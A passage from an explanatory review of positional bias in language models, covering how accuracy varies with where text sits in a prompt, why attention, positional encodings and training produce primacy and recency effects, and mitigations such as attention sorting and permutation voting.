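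Some tasks produce a strong primacy effect and no U-shaped curve. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose which candidate materials to test next. When the prompt listed every candidate steel at once, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose mostly from near the beginning and almost never from beyond the first 100. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list. The effect was much smaller when the researchers presented the candidates in small batches. Position may matter more when a model chooses among many acceptable items than when it looks up a single fact, since it can stop at the first good candidate it finds.

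### How the curve changes with length

By 2025, studies of position had produced conflicting results. Those with prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens tended to find the U-shaped curve, while a test at around 100,000 tokens did not. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the effect of position depends on how much of the context window (the largest number of tokens a model accepts) the prompt fills. A 6,000-token prompt fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but about 5% of a 128,000-token one.

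They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of each. The relevant text stood at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant padding. It might state that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question then asked for something stated outright (is Julie younger than Julian?), and a reasoning question asked for something that followed from it (is Samantha younger than Julian?). The researchers measured each bias against the middle:

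- primacy = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle
- recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The primacy and recency effects were both positive while the prompt filled less than half of the context window, so performance by position followed a U shape. Beyond that point, the recency effect held steady but the primacy effect collapsed, leaving a recency bias. On retrieval questions, performance became worse with the relevant text at the beginning than in the middle. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the text was at the end, next best when it was in the middle and worst when it was at the beginning.

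Position affected reasoning mostly because models failed to find the text in some positions. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, its accuracy on the matching reasoning question varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all.

Earlier results fit this account. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent text, and that in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the beginning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found the same reversal in small models trained on sequences of only 96 tokens. At that length, they did better with answers near the beginning. At 768 tokens, the standard version recalled about 21% of answers from the first tenth of the context and 42% from the last tenth. Picking a value from the context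 at random would have scored 25%.

The size of the context window may only be a proxy for another factor, such as how much long text a model saw in training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the open model Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long documents. At first, the model gave correct answers a much lower probability when the relevant text was between 30% and 80% of the way through the input. This difference shrank as training continued.

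### Real search results

Nearly all of these experiments place one useful text among useless ones. Real search results may contain several useful passages or none, along with passages that only look useful. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether position still matters under those conditions.

They first measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was by giving a model the question and the passage, and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. A passage that scores above 0.8 is a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 is a weak distractor. Good search systems returned more hard distractors, since a passage that closely matches a question is more likely to be misleading as well as more likely to be right. For over 60% of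 questions, the top ten results from the systems that search by meaning included at least one hard distractor.

In a controlled test with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy followed a shallow U-shaped curve across answer positions. With weak distractors, it was 80.8% with the answer first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Hard distractors misled the model 36–44% of the time when they were at the beginning or end, but 28–34% of the time when they were in between. A passage at the beginning or end therefore influences the model more, whether or not it contains the answer.

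The researchers then arranged the top five passages from real searches in several ways. The table gives accuracy (in %) for the search system that used meaning-based search and a second model to re-sort the results.

| Model | Best match first | Best match last | Random order | Best matches in the model's favoured positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
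| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

No arrangement of the passages gave significantly different results from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the top search results containing both correct passages and hard distractors. Moving the top results to a favoured position gives both kinds more influence on the answer, and the two effects roughly cancel.

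This is good evidence that rearranging a handful of search results gains little. It is weaker evidence about longer lists, because five passages have hardly any middle and the effect measured under controlled conditions was only a few points. The figures are also averages, and a model can be equally accurate with two orders while getting different questions right, so an individual answer could still depend on the order. For all four models, placing the best match last, next to the question, did at least as well as placing it first, which is compatible with a small recency effect that the test could not confirm.

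### Rules in configuration files

Coding agents often start a session by reading a configuration file of rules to follow throughout. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether a rule's position in the file matters. The rule told Anthropic's Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the rule, the agent added this comment to none of 524 functions, so any such comment showed that the agent was following the rule.

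Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with a rule in a 250-line file 67.7% of the time when the rule was on line 2, 63.2% on line 63, 64.0% on line 128, 64.0% on line 187, and 61.8% on line 250. With 50 sessions per position, McMillan found no significant difference between any two positions and no sign of a U-shaped or steady trend across them.

McMillan notes that the study could rule out position effects larger than about 6 percentage points, but not smaller ones, and that a separate Bayesian analysis gave no positive support for the absence of an effect. The observed gap between the top and bottom of the file was 5.9 points in favour of the top, which would be a primacy effect if it is real.

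Line position may also matter little in this test because the agent reads the configuration file before it reads or writes any code. By the time it has written several functions, lines 2 and 250 are both far back in the context. Compliance varied more over the course of the session. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and says that it needs independent replication.

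### Documents that look new

A model may also prefer a document because of the date on it. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in reranking, where a search system retrieves passages and a language model sorts them by relevance. The test used 129 queries from two public collections, one from 2021 and one from 2022, with 100 passages for each query.

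Each model first sorted the passages without dates. The researchers then added a line such as "Published on 2025/01/01" to the start of each one. They gave the passage in 100th place the 2025 date and went back one year for each place up the list, so the top passage was dated 1926. The model then sorted the list again. The order should have stayed about the same if the dates had no effect, and reversed if the model ranked passages only by date, newest first.

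In a second experiment, the models compared pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, the researchers dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, then asked again with the passages in the same order. They ran this test only on the four open models.

| Model | Top ten newer by, 2021 queries (years) | Top ten newer by, 2022 queries (years) | Choices reversed |
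|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 8.9% |

The mean date of the top ten moved forward for every model, by up to 4.78 years. GPT-3.5-turbo made the largest single move, shifting a passage 95 places, and every model moved at least one passage 61 or more places in each collection. Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones from the same company, but all were affected. Llama 3 70B, however, reversed more choices than the 8B version when both passages were highly relevant.

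The dates rose by one year per place, so a shift of 4.78 years is also a shift of 4.78 places. The original top ten had dates from 1926 to 1935, with a mean of 1930.5. After the second sort, the mean was about 1935.3, so the new top ten had previously stood an average of 4.78 places lower than the original top ten. A different spacing of dates would have given a different figure in years.

A weakness of the design is that the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership made it newer. A model unaffected by the dates would also have produced a positive shift if it sorted a little differently the second time. The bottom ten started with the newest dates, so the same reshuffling would have made them older, as Fang and colleagues observed. Some reshuffling was likely anyway, because the second sort started from the output of the first instead of the original list.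 All the shifts were significantly different from zero, but they should be compared with the shifts that unstable sorting alone would produce.

The paired test has a similar problem. The new date always went to the passage that the model had rejected, so every changed choice counted as a preference for newness, including any caused simply by adding text when the decision was close. Larger models may have done better partly because they are more consistent. The dates could also be a legitimate clue, because a passage about smartphones dated 1926 is obviously mislabelled and a reader might trust it less. The results make a preference for new dates plausible, especially in Llama 3 8B, but its true size could be much smaller than published. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024.

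### Testing position and date separately

Reordering two dated documents shows whether a model keeps choosing the same position or the same document. If it keeps choosing the same document, the cause could be either the date or the content. Swapping the dates shows which, but a test that only swapped dates would miss a position effect.

A complete test varies both. With two equally relevant documents, A and B, it takes four prompts. Suppose a model chooses A with these probabilities:

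| | A has the newer date | B has the newer date |
|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A comes last | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving A the newer date raises its average probability from 0.40 to 0.70, a date effect of 30 percentage points. Moving A from first to last raises it from 0.45 to 0.65, a position effect of 20 points. The average of all four cells is 0.55, so the model also slightly prefers A's content. Unlike the reranking experiment, this design gives each document the newer date equally often, so random changes in the model's choices don't count as a preference for newer dates.

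In ordinary use, the effects of position and date are often impossible to tell apart, because emails, chat histories and news feeds usually run from oldest to newest and the newest item is also the last. If the items have no dates, their order may be the only sign of which is newer, and shuffling them would remove information that the model needs.

### When a newer document is the better choice

When a question concerns something that changes, a model should rely on the newer document. One question in the collection that Nelson Liu and colleagues used was which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The official answer was that he was a free agent, but the Wikipedia snapshot from late 2018 listed him with the Baltimore Ravens. The team released him after the date of the snapshot but before someone wrote down the answer.

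How much to discount an old document depends on how fast the facts in it change. If a fact has a probability h of changing each year, the chance that it has stayed the same for t years is (1 − h)^t. If a player has a 30% chance of changing teams each year, a five-year-old document that names the player's team has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of still being right. The year of a battle doesn't change, so h is zero and the document's age doesn't matter by itself, although a newer account may include better research.

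Search engines already use this reasoning when they favour fresh pages for queries about current events. But as Fang and colleagues point out, most page updates are minor, such as a corrected typo, and still reset the "last updated" date. Website owners can exploit this to make old content look new. A date is therefore useful evidence only if it shows when someone last checked or changed the relevant fact, and the date line at the top of a passage rarely makes that clear.

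## Why position matters: attention, positional encodings and training data

There are two main explanations for why models tend to use the beginning and end of a context better than the middle. The architecture may favour those positions whatever the text contains, or training may reward models for remembering some positions more than others. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models, but a newer design without attention provides a useful comparison.

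### Why early tokens gain influence

Most language models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This restriction, called the causal mask, stops a model from seeing the next token while learning to predict it. It also means that every token can attend to the first one, while the last token is visible only to itself.

Suppose a context has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's representation (the list of numbers the model holds for it) is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer mixes representations that already contain parts of earlier tokens, so the third token's representation becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%.

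The shares shift because early tokens have more paths to the output. Over two layers, information from the first token can reach the third directly in either layer or through the second token, which makes three paths. The second token has two paths and the third has one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a model made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence on every later token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This holds even when attention is uneven and depends on the text. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed limits, so that every visible token gets at least a small share of attention, ε. If we trace influence backwards from the output, each layer moves some of it to earlier tokens. Whatever reaches the first token stays there, because that token can attend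 only to itself. The share of a later token at position j shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where t grows with the number of layers.

Limiting each token's attention to its nearest neighbours slows this process but doesn't stop it. If a group of opening tokens can all attend to one another, influence gathers on the whole group. Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, tokens usually at the start that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning.

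### The exact curve for an untrained model

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the exact shape of this bias for a model with random weights. Such a model has not yet learned which tokens matter, so it spreads its attention roughly evenly, as in the three-token example. For a long context and H attention layers, the formula is:

influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Here x is a token's position as a fraction of the context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If all positions counted equally, each would have an influence of 1.

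| Layers (H) | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 0.006 |

With three layers, the formula becomes (ln 1/x)²/2, which is 2.65 at x = 0.1 and 0.006 at x = 0.9. The first tenth of the context has about 60% of the total influence, and the last tenth has about 0.02%. With 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury's formula for individual tokens gives the first token 99.99% of the influence.

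A model like this would be useless, since it would ignore nearly everything in the prompt, including a question at the end. Real transformers have other components that give more influence to later tokens.

### Positional encodings

Positional encodings give a model information about the relative positions of tokens. One method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, explain that each attention head has its own slope, m, which sets the size of the penalty. The model exponentiates the scores to get attention weights, so the penalty makes a token's weight decay exponentially: it is multiplied by e^(−m) for each token of distance.

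In a layer with four heads, the slopes are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. The steepest head multiplies the weight of a token 10 places back by 0.08 and almost ignores one 100 places back. The shallowest still multiplies the weight of a token 100 places back by 0.68. Clark and colleagues found that small models trained with ALiBi were better than a standard model at predicting how long people spend reading each word. Adding ALiBi only after training made the predictions worse, so the benefit depended on training with it.

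This decay competes with the growing number of paths from early tokens. For a token d places back in a model with t + 1 layers, Wu and colleagues show that influence is roughly proportional to:

(number of paths) × e^(−md)

The first factor rises with distance and the second falls. Their product peaks at a distance of t/(e^m − 1). In a 32-layer model, the peak is about 109 tokens back with a slope of 1/4, and about 7,900 tokens back with a slope of 1/256. With the shallower slope, the first token would therefore have the most influence in any context shorter than about 7,900 tokens. A real ALiBi model mixes several slopes, so neither figure describes a whole model. With one slope, the curve has a single peak, so it is a hump rather than a U.

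Most recent models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE) instead. An attention score measures how well a vector from the current token matches one from an earlier token. RoPE rotates both vectors by angles that grow with their tokens' positions, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the model uses only its slowest rotation, θ, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Attention then decays roughly as e^(−c(dθ)²), where d is the distance in tokens and c is a constant. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, (dθ)² is only 0.01, so attention decays much more slowly than with ALiBi.

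During training, models can learn to use even a weak positional signal, as the label-copying heads studied by Yu and Ananiadou show. Its effect varied by task. In Llama-7B, removing the signal reduced the spread in accuracy between example orders from 0.26 to 0.15 on Amazon reviews, but only from 0.42 to 0.39 on news topics.

Wu and colleagues also tested their theory on small attention-only networks. Each network read eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers strengthened the preference for early items with every encoding they tried. ALiBi-style decay shifted the preference towards recent items, and RoPE did the same less strongly.

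### Residual connections

In each layer of a transformer, attention gathers information, which is added to the token's existing representation rather than replacing it. This addition, called a residual connection, gives every token a direct path through the layers, and the last token's path ends at the output.

In Chowdhury's model, each layer keeps a share 1 − α of the old representation and takes a share α from attention. This gives the last token an extra (1 − α)^H of the total influence, which is 12.5% with three layers (H = 3) and α = 0.5. The rest of the influence follows a flatter curve than before, with values of 1.57 at x = 0.1, 0.66 at x = 0.5 and 0.42 at x = 0.9. Influence therefore falls steadily from the start of the context and then jumps at the final token, forming a lopsided U.

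To check this, Chowdhury built the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B model with random weights and measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the last token's representation. The rank correlation between the measurements and the theoretical curve was 0.99. Removing RoPE made practically no difference. In an untrained model, the vectors that RoPE rotates point in random directions, so rotating them doesn't systematically favour any distance.

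The jump at the final token doesn't fully explain recency bias. The last token of a prompt usually belongs to the question or to a cue such as "Answer:", so extra influence for that token alone would not favour the last document or example. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the peak was wider, covering the final 10–15% of the context, and Chowdhury attributes this width to training. The trained model also had peaks at the boundaries between documents, which the randomly initialised model lacked.

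Normalisation is another possible source of recency bias. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's representation to a standard size, often with a method called LayerNorm. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make attention favour nearby tokens even without positional encoding. After one layer, each token's representation contains a little of every token before it, so neighbours have more content in common than distant tokens. Once LayerNorm has equalised the sizes, attention scores depend on how similar two representations are, so nearby tokens score higher.

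The effect was almost invisible when Kim and colleagues simulated it with ten random 64-dimensional vectors. In the first layer, each token's attention weight on itself was about 3,000 times its weight on any other token, so the vectors barely mixed. When the vectors shared a component, as the token vectors of trained models usually do, scores rose clearly from the earliest token to the latest. Residual connections weakened this effect, even though they strengthen recency by the direct route. The analysis covers attention scores in a model with no learned weights, so it doesn't measure how much each token influences a trained model's answer.

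### Why real models do not collapse onto the first token

According to the theorem for attention-only models, the output of a deep enough model should depend almost entirely on its first token. Models with dozens of layers don't behave this way, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) shows that residual connections can resolve the discrepancy, but only if attention changes the representation little enough.

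In their version of the theorem, each layer has its own attention share, λ, which plays the role of α. Over infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the shares add up to a finite total, but the first token still ends up with all the influence if the total grows without limit. Any fixed share above zero, however small, leads to the second outcome. Chowdhury's formula behaves the same way. With α = 0.5 and 24 layers, the last token's extra influence is 0.5²⁴, or less than one ten-millionth.

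Real models have a limited number of layers, so the actual size of their shares matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured these shares in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used them to predict each token's influence on the output. They compared the predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The error is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the context. It was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with every share set to one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. They also strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

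Chowdhury objects that shares measured in a trained model already reflect its training, so the results can't show what the architecture does alone. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the predictions circular, because Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated the shares without using the influence measurements. For the ALiBi models, they also removed the text's effect on attention, leaving only the causal mask, the fixed slopes and the shares. The error was still only 0.02 for MPT-30B and 0.15 for MPT-7B. These predictions don't include a separate effect of normalisation, so such an effect may not be needed to explain the overall shape.

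The main tests used contexts of 256 tokens. The researchers measured a token's influence by how much the output changes when the token changes, which is different from how often the model finds a fact at that position or how much weight it gives a piece of evidence in a judgement. They leave the link between influence and accuracy for future work.

### What training asks a model to remember

The 2025 paper *Lost in the Middle* explains the U-shape as an adaptation to training. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was free recall of the whole list. In the other, running span, the model had to output only the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random. It therefore had to output the final word in every running span trial, but the seventh word from the end in only one trial in seven.

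Models trained on free recall remembered nearly every word wherever it appeared. They showed primacy mainly by tending to start with the first word and continue in order. Models trained on running span showed recency, as expected, since they never had to recall anything from earlier in the list. When GPT-2 models trained on both tasks tried to recall the whole list, their accuracy followed a U-shape. Training to recall recent words had affected a task in which every word mattered equally. The Llama model trained on both tasks still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

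Free recall gives every position equal importance, so the training task doesn't explain primacy by itself. The researchers therefore trained two other designs on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running memory, also showed strong primacy. T5 did not, and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list. T5 is an encoder-decoder, and the part that reads the list lets every word attend to every other, including later ones. These results fit the idea that processing text in one direction creates primacy, although T5 differs from the other models in more than its attention mask.

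Attention sinks also seem to play a part. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks made free recall worse, especially for the first word, but did not significantly change running span. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

The U-shape appeared in Chowdhury's untrained Qwen2 model, as expected if the architecture is responsible. A second set of experiments by Wu and colleagues provides evidence that training also matters, because the shape changed with the position of the right answer in the training data. Two-layer networks with positional encodings learned a U-shape when the answer was always either first or last, and learned to favour the middle when it was always there. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding could learn a preference for the beginning but not for the end. Training on answers in random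 positions produced no U-shape, but a preference for early items remained.

The two explanations are therefore mostly compatible. The architecture gives a model an initial positional preference and affects which other preferences it can learn, and training strengthens or weakens them. The explanations differ more over whether ordinary training can remove the disadvantage of tokens in the middle of the input. Chowdhury argues that this is hard because tokens with little influence on the output also produce weak training signals. In Qwen2-0.5B, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after.

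However, the small Llama model recalled words from the middle of a list almost perfectly, and the accuracy of the large models tested in 2026 varied only slightly with position. These results can be consistent with the influence measure, because a token with little influence on average may still have enough to determine the answer when a question depends on it. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measure predicts retrieval accuracy.

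Predicting the next word depends mostly on nearby words, so it is plausible that training produces a bias towards recent text. However, this explanation lacks a direct measurement of how much prediction depends on words at each position in ordinary text, and Wu and colleagues describe the positional pattern of natural language as unclear. Training could also explain why primacy disappeared with long prompts in the experiments by Veseli and colleagues, if the models were rarely trained to use the openings of such long texts. Counting paths through the causal mask does not obviously explain the change.

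### Measurements inside trained models

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measured the bias in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The researchers moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that each word appeared once in every position. At each layer, they estimated how much each position contributed to predicting the next word.

The last two positions contributed about 30–40% in the early layers and nearly 100% in the final layer, compared with 20% if all positions had counted equally. The contribution of the first two positions peaked early and then settled at a lower level. With 50-word windows, a dip in the middle became clearer. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern (correlations above 0.99), so it doesn't depend on the meaning of a particular text. Training could still be a cause, because all four models were already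 trained.

These results and the theory that early tokens gain influence with depth can both be true, because the theory traces influence back to the original words, while the results show where the relevant information is stored at each layer. A decoder predicts the next word from the last token's representation, so by the final layer all the relevant information must be there, even if it came from the first word. The rise towards 100% is therefore partly a result of how decoders work, and doesn't mean that information from the beginning has been lost.

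The effect of position also depended on word type. Words such as "the" and "of" contributed relatively more when they were near the end, while nouns, verbs and other content words had a stronger primacy effect. This makes sense if grammar depends mostly on nearby words and earlier words can supply the topic.

### Models in which memory fades by design

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. At each token, the model multiplies each channel of the old memory by a discount factor between 0 and 1, then adds new information. A channel with a factor of 0.99 keeps 37% of its old content after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000.

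Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that a token's influence on the output of such a layer falls at least exponentially with distance, with the factor closest to 1 setting the slowest possible rate. They found this exponential decline in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training. They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two 7-billion-parameter models to retrieve it. Mistral, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral did better when the statement was near the end.

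Another test had models classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding random noise to the last 32 pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start, which reduced it from 58.0% to 44.7%, than from noise at the end, which reduced it to 53.5%.

Adding layers helps a state-space model use more distant text, but only up to a point. Each layer blends a token with those before it, and in a very deep model the representations become hard to tell apart, which is called over-smoothing. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, attribute both over-smoothing and the difficulty of using distant text to decay factors that cluster in a narrow range, which leaves the model with too few different memory spans. Wang and colleagues address this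 by fixing one channel's factor at 1, so that its memory never fades, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current token. This improved recall of distant items and let the models benefit from more layers.

Despite this decay, some state-space models also show primacy. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. Adding random words between the list and the question lowered accuracy, especially for the last statements, as expected if recency comes from a fading memory.

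The researchers traced primacy to a small number of channels that kept at least 70% of their early content to the end of the list. Blocking the first statement from these channels sharply reduced the model's ability to recall it, while blocking it from randomly chosen channels had little effect. Falcon Mamba has no attention, so this primacy can't come from attention paths or attention sinks.

The length of the text may explain why Mamba-Codestral did worse with statements near the beginning. At the same rate of decay, a channel that keeps 70% of its content over one list would keep only about 3% over a text ten times as long.

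## Making order matter less: changes to attention and training

Contextual calibration corrects a model's label probabilities after it has read the prompt. Other fixes act earlier, by changing the order of the text, the way attention works or the model's weights. These fixes can stop the answer from depending on an item's position without raising accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer for every order.

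The easiest thing to try is a better instruction. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested this by asking three models for the most common label in prompts of 2,000 items. One version of the prompt reminded the model to use every item, another suggested counting in groups and adding up the counts, and a third had the model write its own instructions. Counting in groups gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite its largest overall improvement, but the gain still depended on the order of the items.

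### Moving the useful document to the end

Attention sorting accepts that a model has a recency bias and moves the useful document to where the model reads best. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, noticed that the document with the answer drew more attention than an irrelevant document in the same position, even when the model failed to use it. Their procedure has four steps:

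1. Give the model the documents and the question, and generate one token of the answer.
2. Measure how much attention each document receives from that token, across all layers and heads.
3. Rearrange the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
4. Repeat the first three steps if necessary, then generate the full answer.

Repeating the sort helps because a document far from the end receives less attention due to its position. One sort may move it only to the middle, and the next can then move it closer to the end.

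Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method on three open 7-billion-parameter models. They asked about invented people whose biographies GPT-4 had written, so the models could not answer from memory. With about 180 biographies in the context, repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two models. The third, which had extra training on questions about long texts, improved to the level of Claude 2.

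The method is slow because it needs several rounds. In *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an automated research system to test whether sorting once could be enough. Nearly all the documents in such a prompt are irrelevant, so the attention they receive at each position provides an estimate of the position bias. The system removed this estimate from the scores before sorting. The table shows accuracy (%) on 600 questions with about 28,000 tokens of biographies.

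| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the first model, a single sort was enough and the correction changed nothing. For the second, which had a severe recency bias, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because the system's settings were chosen on the same questions used for scoring.

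Attention sorting is less reliable when the other documents are misleading. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested it on Tulu-2-7B with 20 documents. Average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 94.2% on the invented biographies, where the distractors were random, but fell from 46.3% to 44.6% on real Google questions, where the distractors were closely related to the question. Vicuna-7B gained 6 points on the same Google questions, so sorting can still help when the distractors are closely related. But a document can attract attention because it looks relevant, and if its answer is false, sorting puts that answer in the best position in the context.

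### Voting over shuffled orders

Permutation self-consistency runs the same prompt several times with the items in random orders and combines the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed it for having a model rank a list, in *Found in the Middle* (unrelated to the other paper with that main title). The combined ranking is the one that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs.

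Suppose three runs rank the passages A, B and C as B-C-A, B-A-C and C-B-A. Two runs put B before C, two put C before A, and all three put B before A. Taking the majority order for each pair gives the combined ranking B-C-A. If that is the correct order, the last two runs each had one pair in the wrong order, and the vote corrected both mistakes.

With 20 shuffles, the method improved all seven models on three sorting tasks. Scores measured correlation with the correct order, with 100 being perfect. On sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, GPT-4 rose from 83.5 to 89.6, GPT-3.5 from 64.0 to 75.2 and Llama 2 7B from 8.7 to 24.2. Gains were smaller when the models ranked search results, averaging 5% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-3.5. RankVicuna gained only 0.4%, probably because it had already been trained on shuffled lists.

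Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of twenty. The runs can be done in parallel, so the main cost is money rather than delay, and the method works on commercial models that return only text. Tang, Zhang and colleagues proved that the vote converges on the true ranking if every run gets at least some pairs right and orders the rest at random. But real errors aren't always random. If a model overrates long passages regardless of their position, it will do so in all 20 runs, and voting won't correct the error.

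### Subtracting the effect of position

Hsieh and colleagues tried to correct the attention itself. They assumed that the attention a document receives at position k is a simple sum:

attention = relevance of the document + bias of position k + noise

Putting a meaningless dummy document at position k and measuring the attention it receives gives an estimate of the bias there. Subtracting this from the attention a real document receives at the same position leaves the real document's relevance, up to a constant that is the same for all documents. Contextual calibration uses "N/A" in the same way.

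Suppose the first document receives an attention score of 0.10 and one in the middle receives 0.05, while a dummy document would receive 0.09 and 0.02 in those positions. Subtracting the dummy's scores leaves 0.01 and 0.03, so the middle document is more relevant. When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, the document containing it ranked in Vicuna-7B's top three by attention for 21% of questions before the correction and 68% after it. Position bias had hidden the fact that the model usually picked out the right document.

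The sum is only an approximation. If it were exact, the difference in attention between two documents would be the same at every position. When Hsieh and colleagues compared these differences across positions, they found a rank correlation of 0.76.

They then redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected scores, in the last 16 of each model's 32 layers. The table shows accuracy (%) on the Google questions by the answer's position among 20 documents.

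| Model | Attention | 1st | 10th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Original | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | Corrected | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 58.1 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Original | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Corrected | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 53.9 |

Vicuna's accuracy gap between the best and worst positions fell from 25 points to 15, partly because it lost accuracy at the first position. Tulu's gap fell only from 22 points to 18, but it gained far more accuracy overall than Vicuna did.

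The correction takes roughly one extra pass through the model for each document position and requires access to the model's internals. Hsieh and colleagues warn that removing the bias may do harm when a text puts its most important points at the beginning and end.

### Attention that cannot depend on order

Two methods go further and make it mathematically impossible for the order of chosen items to affect the output. Both change the causal mask and the position numbers, the two parts of a transformer that carry information about order.

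*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting. Suppose a multiple-choice question occupies positions 1 to 10 and is followed by three options of three, four and three tokens. Set-based prompting numbers every option from position 11, as if each came straight after the question. The attention mask stops the options from attending to one another. The text after them starts at position 15 and can attend to all three. Attention adds up the contributions of the tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two options leaves the result unchanged.

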